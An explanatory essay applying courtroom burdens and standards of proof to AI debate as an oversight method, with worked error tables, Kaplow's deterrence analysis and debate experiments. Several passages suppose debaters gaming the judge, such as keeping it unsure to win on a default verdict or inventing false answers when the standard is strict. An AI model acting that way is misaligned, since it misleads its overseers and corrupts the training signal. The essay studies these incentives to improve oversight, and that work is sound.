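# Burdens and standards of proof as judging rules for AI debate

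## What are burdens and standards of proof, and what is an AI debate?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a less capable judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Courts have long worked in much the same way. Lawyers argue over events the jurors did not see, and the jurors often stay unsure, so the law has rules about who has to show what, how sure the jurors must be, and who wins when nobody has shown anything. Lawyers call these rules burdens and standards of proof. Anyone who designs an AI debate must answer the same questions.

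### A dispute over a surgeon's care

A patient wakes from an operation with a damaged nerve and sues the surgeon. She says he was careless, and he says the operation puts this nerve at risk even when it is done well. The jurors did not see the operation, and most of them know nothing about surgery.

Under the Florida Statutes' *Medical negligence; standards of recovery; expert witness* (2024), a patient who sues her surgeon for negligence must prove by the greater weight of the evidence that his care fell below the level that reasonably prudent surgeons of his kind accept as appropriate. Her injury does not by itself count against him. If she claims that something he did during the operation injured her, she must also show that the injury was not a necessary or foreseeable result of the same operation done properly.

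Suppose she brings no evidence about how careful surgeons protect the nerve. The trial judge will normally end the case without putting it to the jury, because she has not met her burden of production, which is the duty to bring forward evidence on an issue or lose on it. Now suppose she and the surgeon each call an expert, and the jurors cannot make up their minds. She has produced evidence this time, but she still loses because she carries the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if whoever decides the facts is still not convinced at the end. The standard of proof determines how convinced the jurors have to be.

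People use "burden of proof" for both burdens, which causes confusion. In the Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), Justice O'Connor quoted a treatise that ranks the phrase among the "slipperiest" in the law, then distinguished its two meanings. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The burden of production determines which party must present evidence at different points in the proceeding, so it can shift between the parties during a trial, while the burden of persuasion normally stays where it began.

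Jurors who find both sides equally likely to be right are in equipoise. New Mexico's model instruction for civil juries, in NMOneSource's *Burden of proof; greater weight of the evidence; clear and convincing evidence*, states, "Evenly balanced evidence is not sufficient." The party with the burden therefore loses. A default verdict is the result that a rule prescribes when a party has not made the required showing. In the patient's case, the default verdict is that the surgeon pays nothing, even if no juror believes that he was careful.

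The case is different if a scan shows a surgical clamp inside the patient. Florida's statute treats a clamp, sponge or needle left in the body as prima facie evidence of negligence, meaning evidence that is enough unless the other side answers it. This is a presumption, a rule under which proof of one fact counts as proof of another until the opponent rebuts it. In *Dockswell v. Bethesda Memorial Hospital, Inc*, a case about a drainage tube left in a patient, Florida's Supreme Court made this presumption mandatory whenever such an object is found, even if the patient also has direct evidence of negligence, according to Justia's summary.

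Legal systems differ on how much of the burden of proof a presumption shifts. The jury instruction at issue in Florida would have shifted the burden of disproving liability to the hospital. The ordinary rule in federal civil cases, the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, is weaker. The party facing the presumption has to produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally. The committee comment to the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* explains a presumption of this weaker type as a device that satisfies the burden of producing evidence. So if the surgeon offers a decent innocent explanation for the clamp and the jurors find the evidence evenly balanced, he wins under the weaker rule and loses under the stronger one.

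### Three standards and the reasons for them

The patient's standard, the greater weight of the evidence, is called preponderance of the evidence in most American courts. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, an instruction for jurors in the federal courts of the western United States, describes it as proof that a claim is "more probably true than not true". Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* explains as evidence that leaves jurors with a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. The criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt, is higher still, and judges have struggled to define it. The commentary in the Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* approves telling jurors that they must be "firmly convinced" of guilt, notes that a fanciful doubt is not a reasonable one, and adds that the Constitution requires no particular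 form of words. None of these instructions gives jurors a percentage.

Preponderance is the usual standard in civil cases. The Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) confirms that a more demanding standard applies only when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in other rare circumstances.

The Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy whom a New York family court judge found to have stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. His lawyer objected that the theft had not been proved beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but said the statute required only a preponderance of the evidence. This is a rare case on record in which the standard visibly decided the outcome. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brennan's majority opinion rests on the accused's potential loss of liberty and good name,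 and on public confidence, because the criminal law loses moral force if people are left wondering whether innocent men are being condemned.

Justice Harlan agreed with the result and gave a more general argument, which has had more influence. Someone judging a past event can only form a belief about what probably happened, and will sometimes be wrong. They may accept a false claim (false acceptance), as when a court convicts an innocent man, or reject a true one (false rejection), as when it acquits a guilty man. Raising the standard of proof makes false acceptance rarer and false rejection more common, and lowering it does the reverse, so the choice of standard should depend on how bad each error is. Harlan thought that in a suit over money, a mistake in favor of the plaintiff is no worse than one in favor of the defendant, so the preponderance standard fits. In a criminal trial, he thought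 convicting the innocent is far worse than acquitting the guilty. He cited John Kaplan's 1968 article *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*, which had already expressed the comparison of the two errors as a formula.

The Supreme Court defended the middle standard in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had petitioned to have him committed indefinitely to a state mental hospital. He admitted being mentally ill but disputed being dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit him, while Addington wanted the criminal standard. Chief Justice Burger described a standard of proof as a way to allocate the risk of error between the parties. The parties in a private money dispute share that risk about equally, while in a criminal case society bears nearly all of it. Burger reasoned that a man facing indefinite confinement should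 not have to bear half the risk, particularly when jurors might commit someone over a few isolated episodes of odd behavior.

Burger also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and his reasons bear on debate more directly than anything in *Winship*. Doctors and family can notice and correct a mistaken commitment later. Releasing a seriously ill person does not benefit that person. And psychiatric diagnosis rests so heavily on trained impressions that the state might never be able to prove illness and danger beyond a reasonable doubt, however ill the patient. If the honest side cannot meet a standard even when it is right, every case ends in the default verdict, whatever the evidence. Burger acknowledged that he knew of no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three standards, and he suspected that their true effect on decisions might be unknowable.

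### How an AI debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning.

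The verdict is used to train the agents. After training, the user can take the answer that an agent gives at the start and skip the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a more formal account of this idea, along with a later protocol called *prover-estimator debate*. It defines a debate protocol as the rules of the exchange together with the rewards. A protocol succeeds if, at every equilibrium of the resulting game, the answering agent is correct on almost all questions. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither agent could increase its reward by changing only its own strategy.

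Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob answers that Bali is better, and it does sound warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty does not end it, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. An agent also loses if it changes its answer midway. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beat her first answer.

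Debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge cannot check alone, so the judge knows less than the debaters. Irving and colleagues start from the observation that people can often judge work they could not do themselves, and can sometimes spot a flaw only after someone has pointed it out. The claimed flaw may not be real, in which case someone else must show why, and that rebuttal may be wrong in turn. A debate follows one path through this tree of points and counterpoints until it reaches something simple enough for the judge to check.

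Counting primes shows how a debate can narrow a large dispute to one checkable claim. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number x and how many there are up to half of x, which gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and states the counts again. They continue until they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A judge limited to quick computations who checks an answer directly can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can handle PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount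 of memory and any amount of time.

That theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With real debaters, whether debate works depends on the paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper presents this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, also says that people may be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, or may believe whatever they want to believe.

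A good debate protocol should have completeness, meaning that a debater defending a true claim can win, and soundness, meaning that a debater defending a false claim cannot expect to. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a demanding version of both for a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. If the claim is true, Alice can always win by breaking it down honestly, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by honestly following the protocol, whatever Alice does. In Harlan's terms, a failure of soundness produces false acceptances and a failure of completeness produces false rejections. Achieving both properties together is difficult, although either is easy to get by itself, since a judge could reject every claim for perfect soundness or accept every claim for perfect completeness.

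### Debate and the law of evidence

AI debate has been compared with court proceedings since it was first proposed. OpenAI's announcement likened the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury, and Irving and colleagues suggested that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. They also noted that a defense lawyer has to argue for the client, whereas debaters may choose their answers and may both choose the same one. Another difference is that a debater in their game can win by exposing one flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several.

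Cullen O'Keefe developed the parallel in a forum post focused on evidence law, much of which keeps relevant material away from jurors who might misuse it. A commenter cautioned that the criminal standard is in some sense contrary to truth-seeking, because it serves a policy preference for punishing too little over punishing too much, and Harlan would have agreed. A debate designer who borrows "beyond reasonable doubt" also adopts that preference, and needs their own reason to think false acceptances are so much worse than false rejections.

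### The burden in a protocol that never mentions one

*Schaffer v. Weast* shows that when the rules don't assign the burden of persuasion, the winner of a close case can depend on where judges place it. Brian Schaffer's parents thought that the education plan his Maryland school district had drawn up for his disabilities was inadequate, and they sought the cost of a private school. The federal statute gave them a hearing but did not specify who bore the burden. The hearing judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the burden belonged to the district. The hearing judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court finally put the burden back on the party seeking relief, here the parents, and the district won.

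The 2018 debate game has the same gap, because its judge must name a winner but the basic instruction does not cover a judge who cannot tell who is right. Suppose 100 debates, each about whether a claim is true, end in equipoise, and 50 of the claims are true. Accepting every claim produces 50 false acceptances, rejecting every claim produces 50 false rejections, and tossing a coin produces about 25 of each. Each rule produces about 50 errors, so the designer can only choose which debaters wrongly lose.

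If the designer of a debate doesn't assign the burden of persuasion, the judge's habits determine who bears it. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seemed true. If the judge has this bias and there is no rule for ties, the burden falls on whichever debater contradicts what the judge already believed.

Some debate protocols have an explicit default. In the cross-examination protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyzes, a prover makes a series of claims about the steps of a computation, and a cross-examiner may stop at any step and have the verifier check it. If the cross-examiner never stops, the prover wins, so the burden is on the challenger. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the classic protocols similarly make a debater lose for failing to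 find a flaw in the opponent's argument. The 2018 paper also places a burden on a debater who claims that a question is too hard to answer. The debater must successfully argue that ignorance is justified, since otherwise every debater could avoid every question by making this claim.

The paper's one experiment with AI players shows how much such a rule can matter. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One player argued for the true digit and the other lied. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the judge only compared the two named digits, and the honest player won 88.9% of games with six pixels revealed. In a second version, with the same classifier and images, the liar named nothing and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The honest player then had to make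 the true digit look more likely than any of the nine alternatives, while the liar could switch between them. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four.

O'Connor remarked in *Schaffer* that very few cases will be in equipoise. That may well be true of school hearings, where neither side gains much by arranging a tie. But if the default verdict favors one debater in AI debate training, that debater can win just by keeping the judge unsure, and training will reward it for learning how to do so.

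## How does a standard of proof divide errors?

Justice Harlan argued in *Winship* that the standard of proof should depend on how bad each kind of error is. The formula that follows from this idea, which Kaplan applied to jurors in 1968, works for any judge who has to accept or reject a claim.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the judge thinks a claim is true with probability p. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance, meaning how much worse it is to accept a false claim than to reject it. Let R be the cost of a false rejection, meaning how much worse it is to reject a true claim than to accept it. If the judge accepts, there is a 1 − p chance that the claim is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × A. If the judge rejects, the expected cost is p × R. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which rearranges to:

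p > A / (A + R)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong acceptance is relative to a wrong rejection. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the usual reading of the preponderance standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) suggests that a criminal case might treat a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which gives a threshold of 0.9. When p is exactly at the threshold, accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss, so the formula cannot break the tie. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives the same rule and stipulates that a tie means not guilty.

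The best-known ratio for criminal cases comes from William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, who thought it better to let ten guilty people go free than to make one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) mentions two earlier ratios, John Fortescue's twenty to one and Matthew Hale's five to one, which would put the threshold at about 0.95 and 0.83. American judges often quote Blackstone with approval, but according to the same paper, they have refused every request from defense lawyers to read his ratio to the jury as a definition of reasonable doubt.

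### A thousand claims

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities they give to claims match how often those claims are true, so that 70% of the claims they rate at 0.7 are true. Suppose a calibrated judge hears 1,000 claims and rates 200 of them at each of the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The five groups contain 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180 true claims, so half of all the claims are true.

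If the debater defending the claim bears the burden of persuasion and the standard is 0.5, the judge accepts the 400 claims rated 0.7 or 0.9. Of these, 60 of the claims rated 0.7 and 20 of those rated 0.9 are false, for a total of 80 false acceptances. The judge also rejects 20, 60 and 100 true claims from the three lower-rated groups, for a total of 180 false rejections. If the opponent bears the burden instead, the judge also accepts the claims rated 0.5, so there are 180 false acceptances and 80 false rejections. If the judge accepts only the claims rated 0.9, there are 20 false acceptances and 320 false rejections.

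The last two columns of the table count each false rejection as one unit of cost and each false acceptance as five or ten.

| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | Total errors | Cost at 5 to 1 | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept above 0.5 | 80 | 180 | 260 | 580 | 980 |
| Accept at 0.5 and above | 180 | 80 | 260 | 980 | 1,880 |
| Accept only at 0.9 | 20 | 320 | 340 | 420 | 520 |
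| Accept nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Changing who wins ties moves 100 errors from one side to the other and leaves the total at 260. Compared with the first rule, the strict standard prevents 60 false acceptances but causes 140 more false rejections, a net increase of 80 errors. No standard can be expected to produce fewer total errors than a standard of 0.5, however the probabilities are spread, because a judge who always sides with the likelier answer minimizes the chance of error on every claim.

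A higher standard is therefore worth having only if false acceptances are worse than false rejections. If they are five times as bad, which is Hale's ratio, accepting only at 0.9 does the least total harm of the rules in the table. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one requires a probability of about 0.91, so a judge who is never more than 90% sure should accept nothing, and the debates would not affect the outcome.

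DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that a threshold of 0.91 can lead to any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell them apart from the innocent. Treating a false acceptance as ten times as bad as a false rejection gives that threshold, but it need not produce ten false rejections for every false acceptance. In the table, accepting only at 0.9 produces sixteen false rejections per false acceptance. If all 1,000 claims had a probability of 0.95 instead, a judge using the 0.91 threshold would accept them all, making about 50 false acceptances and no false rejections. DeKay concludes that it is a mistake to aim for a particular ratio of errors. A debate designer should likewise decide how bad each error is and accept whatever ratio results.

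### What the judge has to know

The example assumed a calibrated judge, but real judges of debates are not calibrated. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical topics that few people know about. Human judges picked the answer they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of their answers after the debate were right. Only 27.6% of judgments had a confidence of at least 85, and 75% of those were right.

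So confidence was informative, but it wasn't a probability. A designer who read a rating of 85 as a probability of 0.85 would accept the verdict even when a false acceptance is more than five times as bad as a false rejection, but an accuracy of 75% justifies acceptance only when it is up to three times as bad.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured the same problem with Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives a claim and the claim's truth, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the human judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. The judges' score after debate was only slightly better than they would have got by always answering 50%, and their score after consultancy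 was worse.

Judges can also be miscalibrated because of how cases reach them. Pi and colleagues imagine a prosecutor who charges 100 people, each on evidence that makes guilt about 90% likely. The 91 who are guilty all accept a plea bargain, while the nine who are innocent insist on a trial. The jurors then see evidence that makes guilt look about 90% likely, but every defendant at trial is innocent. Pi and colleagues doubt that plea bargaining filters cases nearly this well. Still, a debate system that sends the judge only the answers its debaters dispute filters cases in a similar way, so the judge's probabilities need to account for that.

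The judge also needs a starting probability, which is how likely the claim was before anyone argued about it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a claim is true after the evidence are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Günther's example, the threshold is 0.9, and a judge who starts at 0.13 ends at 0.91 and convicts, while one who starts at 0.12 ends at 0.84 and acquits.

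AI judges can depend on their starting point far more than this. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic, then showed them debates on a specific question within it. The debates changed accuracy by at most five percentage points. Judges with true beliefs went from 91.4% to 93.4%, and those with false beliefs went from 13.1% to 8.1%.

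To make the presumption of innocence precise, Günther proposes setting the starting probability of guilt at one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the judge starts at 0.1, and the evidence has to be 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. If the judge started from even odds, nine times as likely would be enough. Whatever its merits in a criminal trial, this is a poor rule for debate because it counts the harm of false acceptance twice. If half the claims are true, evidence that just meets the 81-times requirement makes a claim nearly 99% likely. The judge then acts as though a false acceptance were 81 times as bad as a false rejection, when the designer had specified nine times.

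A designer could instead use the share of similar claims that turned out to be true in the past. Günther rejects this for criminal trials because the share depends on which past cases count as similar. Debate has the same problem, and it is worst for new kinds of question, where a designer has few past answers to count.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, finds that the usual argument for treating both kinds of error as equally harmful in civil suits is little more than the lack of an obvious reason to choose anything else. He also doubts the claim that criminal trials need a stricter standard because so much is at stake. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, and multiplying both harms by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. He points out that a doctor deciding on surgery weighs the benefit to a patient who has the disease against the harm to one who doesn't, and that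 nobody would instead use a rule that ten sick patients should go untreated before one healthy patient has a needless operation.

Likewise, a question's importance doesn't by itself justify a strict standard in a debate. The designer has to show that accepting a wrong answer would be worse than rejecting a right one, and roughly by how much.

### Is a high probability enough?

Under the formula, a judge who is calibrated and knows the costs needs only a probability above the threshold. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen disagreed. *The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) describes a rodeo where only 499 of the 1,000 spectators paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that a given spectator didn't pay is 0.501, so if the organizers sue him for the price of admission, they should win on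 a preponderance of the evidence. Cohen found this manifestly unjust. The organizers could also sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admissions, although 499 people had already paid.

Ruling against every spectator makes 499 false acceptances, and ruling for every spectator makes 501 false rejections. If both errors are equally bad, the formula favors the organizers by two errors in a thousand, but it favors the spectators if charging someone twice is even 1% worse than letting someone in free. This narrow margin may explain some of the unease about the rodeo, but it doesn't explain the unease about a harsher version of the puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack and kill a guard, and nobody knows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, well above Blackstone's threshold, yet few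 people would convict any of them on that evidence.

Some defenders of thresholds think this reluctance is a mistake. Courts convict on the word of eyewitnesses, who are often wrong, and some American appeals courts have upheld convictions that rested on little more than a DNA match from a database search. Other defenders keep the threshold but dispute the probability. The legal scholar David Kaye argued that when a plaintiff offers only a statistic, the lack of other evidence is itself a reason for suspicion. This is a good answer when better evidence should exist, but in the rodeo case none is available.

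Allen and Stein (2013), in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reject probability thresholds and want jurors to ask which side's story makes more sense. One of their reasons concerns a plaintiff who must prove both that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it. If each point has a probability of 0.7 and the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.49, and she loses even though she has proved each point to the required standard. They regard this as a paradox that the law should avoid. It is a useful warning for AI debate, because a judge who finds each of two independent steps in an argument 70% likely has no good reason to accept a conclusion that needs both.

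The rodeo has a close equivalent in debate. Suppose an AI system has been right about a certain kind of question 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, a judge could accept all of its new answers on that record without reading the arguments. This is sensible for a user who only wants the most likely answer and has no debate to read. But it is no use for checking a particular answer, because the judge accepts the wrong 10% as readily as the rest. It would also be a bad way to train debaters, because they would get the same verdict whatever they argued.

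### Two debates with different costs

Suppose an AI agent asks permission to delete company files that it believes nobody uses, and two debaters argue over whether this is safe. Deleting files that somebody needs would cost $50,000. Refusing a safe request would cost $500, because an engineer would have to spend the morning checking the files by hand. The ratio is 100 to 1, so the threshold is about 0.99. If the agent makes 1,000 such requests and the judge's probabilities are spread as in the earlier example, the judge should refuse them all, at a cost of $250,000. Approving only the requests rated 0.9 and refusing the rest would cost $1.16 million.

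The company can reduce its losses by requiring the agent to make a backup first, so that a wrong deletion might cost only $1,000 to fix. The ratio then drops to two to one and the threshold to 0.67, so the judge can approve the requests rated 0.7 and 0.9, and the errors cost $170,000 in total. Chief Justice Burger reasoned similarly in *Addington*, where doctors and family could later correct a mistaken commitment.

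These sums treat each mistake as a separate loss, which is reasonable only if no single mistake is disastrous. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* is likewise restricted to low-stakes settings, where an AI system would have to take many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. If one bad action could cause such an outcome, the threshold is so close to 1 that nobody could tell whether a judge's probability had reached it. The sketch also relies on continued training to keep the error rate steady after deployment, but states that developers cannot count on this when the stakes are high.

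A factual question is usually simpler. Suppose a user asks in which of two years a treaty was signed, and each debater defends one of them. Accepting one year means rejecting the other, and a wrong answer does the same harm either way. The threshold is therefore 0.5, and the judge should pick the more likely year unless the protocol allows a draw.

If the developer uses the verdict as a training reward, the two kinds of error may no longer be equally harmful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Their argument supports a threshold above 0.5.

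Their experiments also show that a designer can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. A strong model answered programming and logic problems and defended its answers, and a weaker model judged whether the answers were correct. In some runs, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed. In three of the five model pairs tested, adding the critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The rate at which the judge rejected correct answers barely changed, although a stricter standard would normally have raised it.

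The critic helped by giving the judge better evidence. If the debates in the 1,000-claim example turned the 200 ties into 100 claims at 0.1 and 100 at 0.9, total errors would fall from 260 to 180 with the threshold still at 0.5. In the other two pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and adding it made no measurable difference.

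## How should the standard be set when verdicts train the debaters?

A court's verdict settles a case about something that has already happened, but a verdict in debate training also changes the debaters, because training makes whatever won more likely to appear in the next debate. The threshold formula doesn't account for this change. It divides the errors among a fixed set of 1,000 claims, while debaters who learn from verdicts will start making different claims.

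Courts affect behavior too, since people who expect lawsuits act differently. Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, thinks lawmakers should choose a standard of proof based mainly on how it changes people's behavior.

### Deterrence and chilling

Kaplow considers two groups of people who might end up in court. Some can do something harmful, and others can do something useful that a court could mistake for harm. In medicine, the harmful act might be a careless operation, and the useful one a careful operation on a high-risk patient. Each person compares the benefit of acting with the expected sanction, which is the chance of ending up in court times the chance of losing there times the penalty.

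Suppose the penalty is $1 million. A careless surgeon has a 10% chance of being sued and, if sued, a 60% chance of losing, so the expected sanction is $60,000. For a careful surgeon who takes a high-risk patient, the chances are 5% and 20%, so the expected sanction is $10,000. The prospect of sanctions deters carelessness, but it also leads some careful surgeons to turn high-risk patients away, which Kaplow calls chilling.

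A lower standard of proof raises both figures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many careless operations it would prevent, how many careful ones it would discourage, and how much harm or good each would have done. Courts should find liability on fairly weak evidence if an act does terrible damage, is easily deterred by the threat of a lawsuit, and resembles few useful acts. They should demand strong evidence in the opposite case.

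The 50 percent rule leaves all of this out, because it depends only on whether the person in court probably did the harmful thing. Kaplow attributes much of the rule's appeal to 50 percent being a focal point, a number that people settle on because it stands out. The only other such numbers are 0 and 100, which nobody wants. He also objects to the claim in *Addington* that society has little interest in who wins a private suit over money, because if that were so, it would be unclear why civil courts exist.

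He admits that his own rule requires information courts seldom have, but he argues that the 50% rule requires nearly as much. The probability that a defendant was careless depends on how many careless and careful surgeons reach the court, which depends on the standard. There may be several strengths of evidence at which a borderline defendant is 50% likely to have been careless, or none.

### How a stricter standard can add wrongful findings

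Suppose patients sue 100 careful surgeons a year over high-risk operations, and courts wrongly find against 20 of them. Lawmakers then raise the standard of proof, which cuts a careful surgeon's chance of losing in court to 10%. Surgeons feel safer and accept three times as many high-risk patients. Now 300 careful surgeons are sued and courts wrongly find against 30, ten more than before, even though each surgeon who is sued is better protected.

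According to Kaplow, whether this happens depends on how many useful acts the old standard was only just discouraging. He says it can also happen when the police investigate only after a crime. A stricter standard deters fewer criminals, so there are more crimes and more investigations, and more innocent people come under suspicion.

The surgeons' example also shows why the number of wrongful findings is a poor measure of a legal system, since many more patients are getting their operations. The ratio of correct to wrongful findings can mislead even more. Kaplow imagines police who ticket parked cars at random and a court that upholds each ticket on a coin toss. Drivers gain nothing by paying the meter, so none do. Every ticket the court upholds is therefore correct, and the ratio is infinite. A system that deterred nearly all wrongdoing would have a very low ratio, because almost everyone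 left to convict would be innocent.

### What the standard rewards in a debate

In Kaplow's analysis of courts, accepting a claim punishes the person whose conduct is at issue. In debate training, accepting a claim rewards the debater who made it, and rejecting it punishes that debater. A high standard for accepting answers therefore works like a low standard for finding people liable, because both make punishment more likely. Deterrence corresponds to the gap between the rewards for true and false claims, and the chilling of legitimate conduct corresponds to the loss of true answers that are hard to defend.

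The 1,000-claim example, with 500 true claims and 500 false ones, gives these acceptance rates:

| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept above 0.5 | 64% | 16% | 0.48 | 4 |
| Accept at 0.5 and above | 84% | 36% | 0.48 | 2.3 |
| Accept only at 0.9 | 36% | 4% | 0.32 | 9 |

The difference between the acceptance rates of true and false claims shows how strongly the verdicts reward honesty. Suppose a debater earns 100 points for an accepted claim and none for a rejected one, and the designer deducts points for computing time. The deduction is 40 points for finding the true answer to a hard question and nothing for inventing a false one. Under the first rule, a true answer earns 64 points on average, or 24 after the deduction, while an invented one earns 16, so the debater does better by finding the true answer. Under the 0.9 standard,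 a true answer earns 36 points, or −4 after the deduction, while an invented one earns 4. The debater then does better by inventing answers, and a debater that refuses to lie does better by not answering.

Over 100 such questions, the judge accepts 64 answers under the first rule, all true, and about four under the strict rule, all false. Raising the standard has therefore increased false acceptances. This assumes that the judge still requires the same strength of evidence as before and doesn't notice that the debater has changed. Claims rated 0.9 used to be true nine times in ten and are now never true, so a designer has to keep checking the judge's calibration during training.

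The ratio is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an accepted answer, because by Bayes' theorem, multiplying the starting odds that a claim is true by the ratio gives the odds after the judge accepts it. If half the claims are true, a ratio of 4 means 80% of accepted claims are true, and a ratio of 9 means 90% are. If only one claim in ten is true, a ratio of 9 means 50% are. But the ratio doesn't measure how often the judge accepts true claims. A judge who accepted 0.9% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones would also have a ratio of 9, while giving the debaters almost no reason to be honest.

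Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, proves that if deterrence is the only concern, the best standard is the one that maximizes the difference. For debate, this means accepting every claim that the evidence has made more likely than it was at the start. When half of all claims are true, the threshold is the ordinary 0.5. When only one in ten is true, the judge should accept anything above 0.1, even though many of those claims will be false. *Preponderance of Evidence*, an economic analysis of negligence law, finds that the preponderance standard gives people the greatest incentive to take care, even if the parties distort the evidence. Kaplow notes, however, that economists in this line of work use "preponderance" for a rule that ignores how common wrongdoing was beforehand, so this finding is not a defense of the 50 percent rule.

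If chilling also matters, the standard can't be set by looking only at the difference between the rewards for true and false answers. That difference influences which answer a debater gives, but a debater deciding whether to attempt a hard question responds only to the reward for a true answer, which falls from 64 points to 36 when the standard rises to 0.9. The losses would also be uneven, because the 140 true claims rated 0.7 earn nothing under the strict rule, so training would teach debaters to avoid claims like them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests which claims these might be. Some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and a researcher's sense of which projects are promising may be hard to defend step by step.

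Kaplow makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug. In these cases, the regulator can weigh the likely benefits and harms of the decision itself, much as in the threshold formula. A debate designer can make the same distinction by using one standard to reward debaters in training and a stricter one before anyone acts on an answer.

### Comparing the rewards for honesty and lying

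Most debate experiments report how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this is the wrong measure for training. They propose the agent score difference, which is the score an agent would earn by arguing for the true answer minus the score it would earn by arguing for the false one. In their example, the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent is truthful and 0.6 when it lies, so the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

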